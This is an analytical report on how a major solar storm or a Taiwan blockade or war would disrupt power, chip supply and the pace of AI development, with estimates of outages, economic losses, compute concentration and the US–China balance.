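In *Addressing Space Weather Impacts on the US Electric Grid*, a presentation from the federal energy regulator, Waggel judged that there was too little information to say which outcome was more likely. Lloyd's has since become less pessimistic. In a later Lloyd's scenario, a Carrington-type storm causes several weeks of disruption.

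In the final version of their national study, published in September 2026, Oughton and colleagues estimate that a once-in-250-years storm would cut off power to 5.1 million people and cost the United States $1.81 billion a day. They regard this as a lower bound because, like Lloyd's, they modelled only overheating.

Their figures could also be too high. The model gives a typical transformer roughly even odds of failing at around 75 amperes per phase, but NERC's rules only call for a heating study at that level, and transformers are not known to fail there. When Verma and colleagues applied a Virginia version of the model to the May 2024 storm, it put 323,000 Virginians at risk of losing power, but the real grid kept supplying everyone. This mismatch makes the model weak evidence about a larger storm.

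A Carrington-sized storm seems most likely to cause a wide blackout lasting hours or days, with much longer outages in a few areas that lose several transformers at once. The longer outages that Lloyd's describes remain possible, since no storm of that size has hit a modern grid.

### How often, and how long repairs take

Lloyd's estimated how often Carrington-level storms occur partly from old sightings of the northern lights. Writers in the Middle East and North Africa recorded five displays of that strength between 817 and 1570, an average of one every 151 years. Lloyd's estimated one storm every 150 years, with a range of 100 to 250. That range gives a 4% to 10% chance in any decade, in line with Samotsvety's 7%. The 150-year estimate gives about a 2% chance over the next three years.

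The Sun is now past the peak of its activity cycle, but some of the largest storms have come in this phase, a forecaster told CNN in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). The strongest storms may also disturb Earth's magnetic field more than scientists had assumed, according to research described in YubaNet's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* (2026).

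Repairs would take longer now than in 2013. In 2014 the US Energy Department reported waits of 5 to 16 months for a large transformer. By mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. The wait in 2026 is probably still around two years or more, because data centres and new power plants keep adding to demand.

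Spares could fill some of the gap. The industry's research institute, EPRI, has suggested that utilities could install temporary transformers within days, according to POWER Magazine. In a 2012 trial, a team moved a set of these transformers from St Louis to Houston and switched it on in under a week. American utilities share spares through several schemes, but in 2017 the federal government decided against a national reserve.

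### Warning, blocking and switching off

Forecasters can see an ejection leave the Sun, but they can't measure the direction of its magnetic field until it reaches spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. For a fast storm, that gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Lloyd's worried in 2013 that these spacecraft were past their planned lives, and the United States launched a new one in September 2025. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely.

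Even a rough warning helps grid operators prepare. Forecasters phoned grid coordinators six hours before the May 2024 storm (NERC, 2024), giving operators time to prepare extra reactive power and reduce the load on vulnerable equipment. American rules require grid companies to have such procedures and to test their networks against a reference storm with an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre, averaged over a wide area and reduced for lower latitudes. Oughton and colleagues' once-a-century storm has local peaks of about 25 volts per kilometre, so a grid that passes the test could still have weak spots.

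Utilities can also put a capacitor in a transformer's ground connection to block the induced current. Lloyd's put the price at $100,000 each, or $100 million for the thousand most vulnerable American transformers. Quebec has protected its grid heavily since 1989, but American utilities have installed very few of these devices. But blocking the current at one substation can push it into another. Capacitors along the line itself have a similar effect, and most long lines in the western United States have them. For this reason, PNNL, a federal laboratory, judged in a study that the western grid was not at substantial risk.

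Disconnecting selected lines costs less. New Zealand's grid operator did this during the May 2024 storm, following a plan it had already prepared. The current through a transformer in Dunedin peaked at about 113 amperes. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 Gannon G5* (Mac Manus, 2025) estimates that it would have peaked at about 200 amperes without the plan.

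Switching off the wrong parts of the grid can increase the losses from a solar storm. Verma and colleagues compared three methods of choosing a few Virginia substations to switch off for six hours. One method increased the modelled losses in 10 of 12 storms, and another increased them in all three historical storms. The third reduced them in all 12, though the researchers had used three of those storms to select it.

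### Where the data centres are

A site's risk depends on its magnetic latitude, which is its distance from the magnetic equator. In NERC's formula, the expected disturbance rises by about 12% per degree. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (Wilkerson, 2025) found that NERC's factors for latitude and rock gave a usable estimate of the storm's peak currents. The magnetic latitudes below are approximate.

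| Site | Magnetic latitude | Grid | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 53° | Eastern | Grid |
| Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | 52° | Eastern | Grid |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | 51° | Eastern | Grid and its own gas plants |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2, Tennessee | 45° | Eastern | Largely its own gas turbines |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 42° | Texas | Grid and its own gas plant |

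The disturbance in Wisconsin would be about three and a half times as strong as in Abilene, according to NERC's formula. Wisconsin is also one of the places where Oughton and colleagues expect the most transformer failures. The three American grids exchange little power, so a collapse in the East would not necessarily spread to Texas.

Taiwan's fabs and South Korea's memory plants lie at much lower magnetic latitudes, around 30° or less, so chip production would probably continue, though a sudden power cut there would be expensive. In 2019, a 13-minute power cut stopped production at a group of Japanese memory plants, and some production stayed down for weeks. Samsung's plant in Texas lost about a month of output, worth roughly $300 million, after the February 2021 blackout.

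Most data centres have batteries that last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, and enough fuel for a day or two. A one-gigawatt campus running on diesel would burn about 1.7 million gallons a day, or nearly 190 tanker loads, so it could hardly keep refuelling through a week-long regional blackout. Some AI sites have less backup than this. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Atlanta site did without on-site generators and battery backup for its AI chips because the local grid was so reliable.

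Data centres with their own gas turbines are much safer, because a solar storm induces large currents only in long power lines. A campus that disconnects from the grid is almost immune to the storm itself, but it still needs gas, and a grid failure can interrupt the supply. In the Texas blackout of 2021, power cuts shut down some of the wells and compressors that supplied the state's power stations.

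Data centres can also make a grid less stable, because they switch to backup power automatically when the voltage dips. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 this removed 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds from the grid operated by PJM, which covers Virginia and much of the Midwest. A solar storm could cause voltage dips over a much wider area at the same time.

### A week without power or a year without transformers

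A week-long blackout would hardly affect the pace of AI development. Laboratories save their training runs frequently, so they would lose a few hours of work, the week itself and perhaps some days restarting the machines. Customers would notice the blackout more than researchers would. Companies with sites on several grids, or with their own turbines, would keep operating, but a developer that rented all its chips in one affected region would stop.

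A year of transformer shortages would do more harm because new data centres couldn't connect to the grid, even though most existing ones would have power. If only half of the chips delivered that year could be switched on, the working stock would grow 1.75-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and by equation 7, laboratories would be nearly five months behind at the end of the year. As with a chip shortage, this is a high estimate. Once the transformers arrived, laboratories could also switch on the idle chips and make up much of the delay.

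The shortage would increase industry concentration by favouring companies that already had large connected sites over those still building. It might also narrow the American lead over China, because most Chinese data centres are at lower magnetic latitudes. China's very long high-voltage lines could offset some of that advantage.

### Who would get the power and the transformers

After a blackout, grid operators first restart power stations and then restore power to hospitals, waterworks and similar services. Data centres usually come later. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator disconnect new large users in an emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department allowed some grid operators to order data centres onto their backup generators. The energy secretary also has special powers over the grid if the president declares an emergency because of a geomagnetic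 storm. A president who considered AI vital to national security could use these powers to favour an AI laboratory, but no president has yet faced that choice.

AI companies could easily outbid utilities for transformers. A one-gigawatt campus holds some 500,000 chips. If each chip rents for $15,000 a year, the figure used earlier, the campus loses about $20 million in rent each day it stands idle, which is more than most large transformers cost. The government could use rated orders to put utilities first, but these wouldn't bind the foreign manufacturers that make most large transformers. They might also have to serve their own governments first if the storm had damaged grids in Europe too.

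### Oversight

No solar storm has interrupted the testing or supervision of AI, so any account of how one would affect oversight is conjecture. A short blackout would probably matter little, since evaluators and laboratories would stop and restart at about the same time. The risk is greater if a laboratory's models keep running on one grid while its monitoring systems, or the staff who watch them, lose power on another. The laboratory would then have to halt the models or run them unmonitored.

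In a long power shortage, a laboratory might cut safety testing to save its remaining compute for customers and research. It might instead test more, because it would have finished models but no way to train their successors. Rationing would also give governments unusual leverage over laboratories, since officials could make power conditional on outside evaluation or, just as easily, on military work.

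A solar storm could also worsen relations between countries. In 1967, one jammed American early-warning radars, and US leaders suspected the Soviet Union until solar forecasters explained the cause (Sidder, 2026, *The Economic Costs of Solar Storms*). A storm that shut down American data centres but not Chinese ones might raise similar suspicions, though forecasters would now probably warn both governments hours in advance.

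## A blockade or war over Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

A conflict over Taiwan could stop nearly all production at the island's chip factories, which none of the shocks described so far did. China claims the self-governing island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) reports that Chinese forces have practised a blockade in recent military exercises, and predicts that a Taiwan crisis would hurt the world economy far more than the trouble in the Strait of Hormuz. Chipmakers could buy gas and helium from other countries when Gulf supplies stopped, but AI companies have few other places to buy chips.

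### Taiwan's share of AI chips

TSMC's Taiwanese plants make most of the logic dies in the world's AI processors and join most of them to their memory. Other Taiwanese companies package chips or build the finished servers. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system, Helios, depends on two Taiwanese packaging companies and three server makers, and OpenAI chose TSMC to manufacture its first in-house chip. Server assembly would be the easiest of these jobs to move because Taiwanese server makers already have factories in Mexico and the United States.

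Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ because they measure different things. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study of a Taiwan conflict uses 62%, which is Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips in 2024. The world total presumably includes the advanced fabs of Samsung and Intel, which mostly make processors for phones and computers. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives about 90% for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI needs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has used 97% for "high-end" chips without defining the term.

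Taiwan's share is larger in narrower categories because they exclude more of its rivals' factories. A fourth common figure, 70%, is TSMC's share of revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, including revenue from its fabs abroad. For AI processors, 90% is probably the most useful figure.

### A quarantine that lets the chips through

In a customs quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan as if it were enforcing Chinese law. In a blockade, Chinese forces would try to stop nearly all ships and aircraft. In an invasion, China would probably blockade the island, bomb it and land troops.

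A blockade is legally an act of war, while a quarantine is not. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a discussion of the think tank's blockade war games, the retired American admiral Scott Swift pointed out that China regards Taiwan as its own territory. China could therefore call even a harsh military operation a quarantine, which would make it harder for other countries to decide when to intervene.

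China could quarantine Taiwan without interrupting the supply of AI chips. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a hypothetical crisis in May 2027 in which China holds live-fire exercises around the island and requires aircraft to land in the Chinese city of Xiamen before flying on to Taiwan. Xi Jinping personally assures the suppliers and customers of TSMC and two other chipmakers that their shipments are safe, as are the coal and gas for the power stations that serve the fabs. AI companies would then keep getting their chips, but only as long as China allowed it. Finished chips usually travel by air, so China could hold up a particular customer's order by controlling a few airports and flight paths.

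China could also use a quarantine to restrict Taiwan's fuel supply. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes an exercise that a Washington think tank and a Taiwanese research centre ran in the summer of 2025. The team playing China quietly persuaded Qatar to delay gas shipments, tampered with Taiwan's grid controls and spread rumours of blackouts. The American team offered replacement gas in return for Taiwanese investment, and the players thought the gas could be on its way within 72 hours. None of the other teams directly confronted China.

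The Iran war has since tested part of that plan. It cut off Qatar's gas, which had been about a third of Taiwan's supply, but Taiwan bought gas elsewhere and the fabs kept running. By the end of August, the switch and higher prices had added more than NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) to the gas costs of Taipower, the state electricity company (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). Taiwan could evidently cope with losing one large supplier while ships from the others could still reach it, but it has not had to cope with losing shipments from all of them.

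### How long the power would last in a blockade

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. Gas generates 50.6% of its electricity, coal 31.2%, renewables about 15.4% and nuclear 1%, according to official figures in SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*, a Taiwanese news feature. In February 2026 the island had enough gas in storage for 11 days.

These figures explain most of what the war games found. When the gas runs out, Taiwan loses about half of its electricity, which matches FDD's estimate. CSIS calculated that if nothing got through, coal would run out in the ninth week, leaving 20% of normal output. That is close to the 18% that sources other than gas and coal supply in the official figures. Oil would last until about week 26, after which output would settle at 16%.

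If Taiwan's electricity supply falls to 20% of its normal level, all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). Stopping chipmaking would be more a political decision than a physical necessity. TSMC used 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, so the government could in theory keep the company at full power by giving it two-fifths of the remaining supply. Hospitals, waterworks, telephone networks and the armed forces would have to share the rest with everyone else, including TSMC's hundreds of local suppliers. FDD's players expected Taiwan's leaders to face this choice and to shut down industry gradually. A government under siege might well keep a few fabs running to remind its allies of what they stood to lose, but that would be hard to justify to people without lights or running water.

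Domino Theory's *How long Taiwan can keep its lights on* reports a more hopeful model. If Taiwan meets its 2027 energy targets, its fuel reserves and renewable sources could supply about 90 terawatt-hours over a year of blockade, or a third of normal use. Wartime rationing could cut demand by 70%, and the supply would just about cover what remained. But 70 of those 90 terawatt-hours would come from renewable sources, which produce only a little over 40 a year at their early-2026 share. Cutting demand by 70% would also require closing most factories, because industry uses more than half of Taiwan's electricity.

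Some preparations would help a great deal. In CSIS's model, a Taiwan that had built up its stocks and taken other precautions would still have 80% of its electricity in the eighth week, compared with 20% if it had replaced coal and nuclear power with renewables and gas. Current policy is partly moving in the wrong direction. The economy ministry wants 26 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity, largely for chipmakers and AI data centres (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*). These plants would make power cuts less likely in peacetime but would need even more gas by ship. Business groups are pressing the government to restart nuclear reactors, which can run for more than a year on one load of fuel.

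Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs is less worried than the war-gamers. In July it rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The Iran war provides some evidence for the ministry's view, but only for shortages that money could solve.

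The United States might break the blockade. In one of CSIS's 26 war games, American and Taiwanese convoys carried fuel from Japan through Chinese attacks. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal, then recovered fully within 20 weeks. More than a hundred merchant ships were lost, and there were thousands of casualties on all sides. Even an undamaged fab could lose months of output in such a blockade.

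A fab might run short of other supplies before fuel. It needs regular deliveries of chemicals, gases, blank wafers and spare parts, and it can't store helium for long. China's dominance in gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, is a weaker threat than it sounds. Stimson notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, and TSMC grew quickly over that period.

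Yadav and Reason write in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that the most advanced lithography machines might not run properly for even a day without someone managing them. TSMC's staff could do the routine work during a blockade, but repairing a serious fault might have to wait for parts or specialists from the Netherlands.

### What an invasion would do to the fabs

Bloomberg Economics expects that a Chinese invasion would begin with a huge missile and air campaign, possibly against American bases in the region as well. Even accurate weapons might hit fabs, because Taiwan is densely built and many military targets are near industrial sites. Cyberattacks could cut the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to go to work. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are spread across several cities on the west coast, which faces China, so no single strike would destroy them all, but they depend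 on the same grid and ports.

Taiwan might also disable the fabs to keep China from using them. Yadav and Reason consider four ways of protecting the industry and doubt most of them. Threatening to blow up the fabs would hardly deter China, which wants Taiwan for reasons other than its chips. Carrying out the threat would ruin Taiwan's economy and perhaps its morale, and would give the United States less reason to fight. Evacuating key engineers would require identifying them quickly and persuading them to leave. Sanctions on China would be hard to sustain. Yadav and Reason find sabotage the most credible option, because damaging a few delicate items, such as the plates whose patterns lithography machines project onto wafers, could halt production while leaving the buildings intact.

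ASML can reportedly disable its machines in Taiwan remotely, which would have a similar effect. A fab captured intact would still need Dutch parts, Japanese chemicals, American software and the cooperation of its engineers. China would therefore be unlikely to gain much advanced chip production from an invasion, at least for several years, and the rest of the world would probably lose access to all of Taiwan's.

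### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of output. That is a larger loss than in the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic. The table shows the estimated fall in output in the first year of each scenario.

| | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
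|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% (assumed) |
| Full blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | not given |

The model combines losses from missing chips, interrupted trade and falling markets. It assumes that factories cut production in proportion to the chips they lack, since a car missing one chip can't leave the assembly line. In its war scenario, output outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and by 65% for cars, machinery and other goods that use chips. The model then uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate the loss to suppliers such as metalworkers.

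The model assumes that trade between China and the United States stops, that US allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and that ports across East Asia lose capacity. If an industry loses both chips and customers, the model counts only the larger loss. In the model, South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI chips, loses 23% of its economic output.

Many of these assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Companies with stocks of chips would hold out longer. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, the world's loss would exceed 15%. To make the war and the blockade comparable, the study assumes that each lasts a year. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war would more plausibly last a few months, and it expects a blockade to end much sooner than the study assumes. A shorter war would still cause a long chip shortage if it destroyed the fabs.

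The financial shock is the weakest part of Bloomberg Economics' model. It assumes that the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, would rise about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The VIX went more than twice as high in March 2020. A war between the two largest economies would surely frighten investors more than the invasion of Ukraine did, especially since the largest technology companies make up over 30% of the S&P 500 share index. TSMC's ten biggest customers are together worth $14 trillion. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash in AI-heavy markets and a slump in investment could add to its estimates.

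A crash would also affect AI laboratories directly. They could lose their supply of new chips and much of their funding in the same week, whereas they had trouble with neither during the Iran war. Lower spending would reduce competition for the remaining chips, but a laboratory that couldn't pay its cloud bill would have to give up some of the chips it rented.

An earlier study estimated the American loss at 11% and China's at 16%. Taiwan News, citing a New York Times investigation, describes it as a confidential 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. Because the report isn't public, outsiders can't check why its estimate for the United States is so much higher than the 6.6% in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario. The most likely reason is that it assumed more factories would stop altogether. Its figure covers only the loss of Taiwan's chips,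 while Bloomberg Economics' lower figure also includes a trade war and a market shock. The association was also lobbying that year for government subsidies for American fabs, and a high estimate would have supported its case.

### What would be left

TSMC has an advanced fab running in Arizona, the first of six it plans there. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States impossible. Taiwan News projects that the United States could have 20% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030. American-made chips also cost about 25% more, but the higher price would matter little in a blockade.

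Packaging is a bigger weakness. TSMC's first AI chip from Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade could leave American-made dies without a plant to finish them. Intel has advanced packaging plants in the United States and Malaysia, and the American company Amkor is building one in Arizona that should open around 2028. Either company could take on some of the work, but it would first have to adapt its packaging process to chips designed for TSMC's process.

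Countries outside Taiwan may have enough capacity to make advanced logic chips for AI. If Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity, they have 38%, about three times the 12% that the largest AI chip designers used in 2025. The 62% and 12% figures come from different sources and may define advanced chips differently, but the margin is wide.

The spare capacity belongs mostly to Samsung and Intel, whose manufacturing processes differ from TSMC's, so Nvidia would have to redesign its chips before they could make them. A redesign usually takes a year or more, and many of the first chips would probably be faulty and the rest somewhat slower. Bloomberg Economics also expects a war to disrupt fabs in other countries because they use Taiwanese materials and packaging. If fighting closed South Korean ports, Samsung and SK Hynix might struggle to export memory too.

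Chinese fabs make few AI chips and would help only Chinese developers. A war might also reduce their output. Bloomberg Economics expects it would leave Chinese manufacturers short of 30% of the chips they need.

AI companies would still have the chips they had already installed, more than half of which would be less than a year old. Some new chips would keep arriving for a few weeks from ships, warehouses and server factories outside Taiwan. Supply would then fall to about a tenth of normal if Taiwan makes about 90% of AI processors. It could fall further at first because of a shortage of chip packaging, and recover later as Samsung and Intel took on more work.

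### Twenty months or fifteen years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong essay, cites two estimates of how long recovery would take. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The 20-month and 15-year estimates in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* differ partly because they measure different things. The 20-month estimate is for how soon rivals could match TSMC's technology. It is plausible only for companies with working fabs, since building a new one has usually taken about three years. Matching TSMC's process is also much easier than replacing its production volume. The 15-year estimate, from 2022, assumes that the world loses Taiwan's fabs, engineers and makers of specialised materials, and would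 have to spend trillions of dollars and relearn skills that TSMC keeps secret.

The fifteen-year estimate looks too pessimistic for AI. Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of the capacity for less advanced ones, so losing it would not be enough to take the world back to the early 2000s. That would also require most factories elsewhere to stop for lack of Taiwanese materials and to find no replacements for a decade. AI companies could also outbid most other buyers, so their supply should recover years before everyone else's, unless a crash had ruined the companies.

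A blockade that left the fabs intact would do far less damage than a war that destroyed them. Bloomberg Economics thinks exports could still take months to resume afterwards if the fabs had stood idle. A chip spends about three months in production, so a power failure that ruined every unfinished wafer would destroy about three months of output, even if the fabs restarted the next day.

### How far AI progress would fall behind

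Whitfill and colleagues' equations give a rough idea of the delay, although their paper doesn't model a Taiwan crisis. The calculation uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example, that the stock of AI chips normally grows 2.5-fold a year and that new deliveries fall to a tenth of their old level. The lower figure in each range comes from directly solving the model's equation for new ideas, and the higher one comes from equation 7.

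| Case | Delay when normal deliveries resume | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month blockade, during which the fabs keep working and store their chips | 1½ to 3 months | Almost none |
| Three-month blockade, after which the fabs need three more months to restart | 3 to 5½ months | 1 to 6 months |
| Permanent loss of Taiwan, with other fabs restoring the old level of supply after 20 months | 12 to 18 months | About 20 months |
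| Permanent loss of Taiwan, with supply climbing back to its old level over five years | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years |

The first case is the mildest because TSMC could deliver its stored chips as soon as the blockade ended. This case requires Taiwan to keep the fabs supplied with power and materials for 13 weeks, which is doubtful unless China lets some ships through. In the second case, two years after the blockade began, AI progress is only a little over a month behind if chip production quickly catches up with its earlier expansion plans. If production never catches up, the delay settles at about six months.

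If the loss is permanent, the lasting delay is longer than the initial one because laboratories gradually run out of ideas they can test on old chips, and every later generation of chips also arrives late. The five-year recovery is an assumption that allows time to build fabs and get them working well. A 15-year recovery would imply a delay of many years, but no model fitted to seven years of data can predict AI progress that far ahead.

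A laboratory that used half of its chips to serve customers could make up for a three-month halt in deliveries by moving about a quarter of those chips to research. It would lose some revenue, and its customers would get worse service for a few months. Moving chips this way would barely help if the loss of supply lasted years.

As in any chip shortage, more capable AI agents could shorten these delays, and a market crash that forced laboratories to shrink would lengthen them. A three-month blockade looks like a manageable setback for AI research, though it could be a disaster for the world economy. The permanent loss of Taiwan would probably delay AI developers by one to five years.

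### How likely a blockade or an invasion is

Bloomberg Economics considers a war unlikely for now. It also considers a total blockade unlikely, because a blockade could lead to war without giving China control of Taiwan. It thinks the most likely course over the next five years is growing pressure short of a major crisis, but that the danger of war is rising as China's forces get stronger and operate closer to Taiwan's.

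*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Together these imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier, or about 10% a year. That is several times the risk that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, though they counted only wars that would derail AI. The essay's author thought 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet against it. The prices date from before the summer of 2026, and Manifold's users trade in play money, so the forecasts deserve only modest weight.

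They probably also exclude blockades, and according to the essay, other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict. In SETN's *中國不動武也能封鎖台灣？*, Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that China might intercept Taiwan's fuel tankers in 2028 or 2029 without using military force. Swift, the retired admiral, doubts the value of such dates. American commanders have often said that Xi wants his forces ready by 2027, and Swift thinks this has drawn too much attention to a single year, although a crisis could start at any time.

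### A war that has nothing to do with AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could easily start sooner than many forecasts of advanced AI assume, and for reasons that predate the AI race. China's leaders may see the next few years as their best chance, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and Xi, who is in his seventies, may want to settle Taiwan's status himself. Those forecasts include a war only as a result of the AI race, with China attacking because it is losing.

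The evidence suggests that AI chips are not China's main reason for wanting Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would bar Chinese companies from having advanced chips made at foreign fabs such as TSMC's, which would make little sense if the government planned to seize those fabs for its AI industry. Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to declare independence.

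The argument about timing is weaker now than when the essay appeared. The essay addressed readers who expected superintelligent AI in the 2030s, and advised those confident of an earlier date to give the argument less weight. If AI systems that do research become more valuable to a company than its human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, only a war within about a year would clearly come first. A later war could still begin for reasons unrelated to AI, but both governments would be fighting it with much more capable AI systems and a much better idea of how valuable the fabs were.

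## What a Taiwan crisis would do to rivalry, concentration and safety

If a crisis stopped chip deliveries from Taiwan, AI development would depend for months or years on the chips already installed. The owners of those chips would gain power over everyone who rents from them, and the balance between the United States and China would start to shift.

### Who holds the compute

Google holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that is its own TPUs. Microsoft is second with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, followed by Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over one million. These five companies own 71% of the total, which implies that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

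Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that time and that Anthropic was probably using more than one million. It also reports that OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google's and Meta's AI teams presumably use mostly chips that their companies own.

About 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% in China. Chinese sites are also smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The 10% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

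### Who keeps working and who is squeezed

The big cloud companies would keep running the chips they already own. Google designs its own TPUs, but TSMC makes them, so Google's future supply wouldn't be protected. Google would still start with the largest stock of chips and wouldn't need anyone's permission to use them.

OpenAI and Anthropic would be less secure. Their contracts protect their access to chips that are already running, but cloud companies can't deliver much of the computing capacity they have ordered without new chips. When a contract for existing chips ends, the owner can raise the price or keep the chips for itself. Google, for example, would have to choose between renting compute to Anthropic and keeping it for its own Gemini models, which compete with Claude. It might prefer the rent, especially if a market crash had left it short of cash.

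If chip supplies from Taiwan were cut off, compute would stay with its current owners, but who uses it could still change. The leading laboratories could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for rented compute, and start-ups that rent by the month would be affected first.

Academic and independent safety researchers would struggle to outbid others in such an auction. At $15,000 a year for an H100, a group with $1.5 million can rent 100 for a year. If the price tripled, it could rent 33. Much research on the inner workings of AI models could continue, because it needs only a few chips and an older model with downloadable weights. Testing the newest agents on tasks that take days is far more expensive, and outside evaluators would also need a laboratory to set aside scarce compute for them. Safety teams inside the laboratories would have access to the models, but would compete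 for chips with paying customers and colleagues working on capabilities.

A government could prevent much of this by reserving 100,000 H100-equivalents for safety research and evaluation, only about half a per cent of the world's stock. In a war, though, the armed forces would probably get priority for any chips the government took.

### The American lead after a cutoff

One view is that the United States would keep its lead because it already has the chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is the number and quality of the chips it owns, even as Chinese models catch up on benchmarks. A cutoff of supply from Taiwan would not take those chips away. In a war, Washington would also stop Chinese companies from renting American compute, so the compute available to China might shrink on the first day.

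The opposite view is that the United States would lose more because its growth depends on Taiwan, while export controls have already forced China to build AI chips without TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwan's, since it would be hard to stop Chinese fabs without bombing them.

The two views are compatible, because one concerns existing chips and the other concerns new ones. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute when deliveries stop, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. At the old growth rate, new chips would have added 92 units a year. Suppose instead that they add only a tenth of that, about nine units a year, with China making three, the United States getting six, and no recovery elsewhere. After three years the United States would have 90 units. China's total would depend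 on its own fabs, and at three units a year it would have 19.

| Chinese output over the three years | Chinese stock | American stock divided by Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| Stays the same | 19 | 4.7 |
| Starts at three units and doubles every year | 31 | 2.9 |

The ratio starts at 7.2, so the United States still leads comfortably in all three cases. Its lead in capability would shrink faster than the table suggests. Equation 7, which links progress to growth in compute, implies that over the three years China would gain about two months on the United States in the first case, five and a half months in the second and a year in the third. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a general belief that the American lead in models is a matter of months. China might therefore close most of that lead just by keeping its output constant.

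That calculation assumes that each country learns only from its own experiments. A sevenfold gap in compute would take about two years of ordinary growth to close, yet Chinese models are only months behind, so Chinese developers must be getting extra help. American companies accuse them of training on the outputs of American models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, and the last few months of the gap could be the hardest to close.

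The largest uncertainty is what Chinese fabs can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. A war would probably cut off memory from South Korea, although it would cripple Nvidia's output too. Much depends on Chinese production even without a crisis. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects that if the United States enforced strict controls, its installed compute in 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese firms could use with weak growth in Chinese chip production, but only five times as much with strong growth.

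Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This can be true even if America depends more on Taiwan for AI, because Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what industries buy from one another. The estimate therefore covers the whole economy, including the factories that put ordinary chips into phones and cars. China could suffer the deeper recession and still gain ground in AI.

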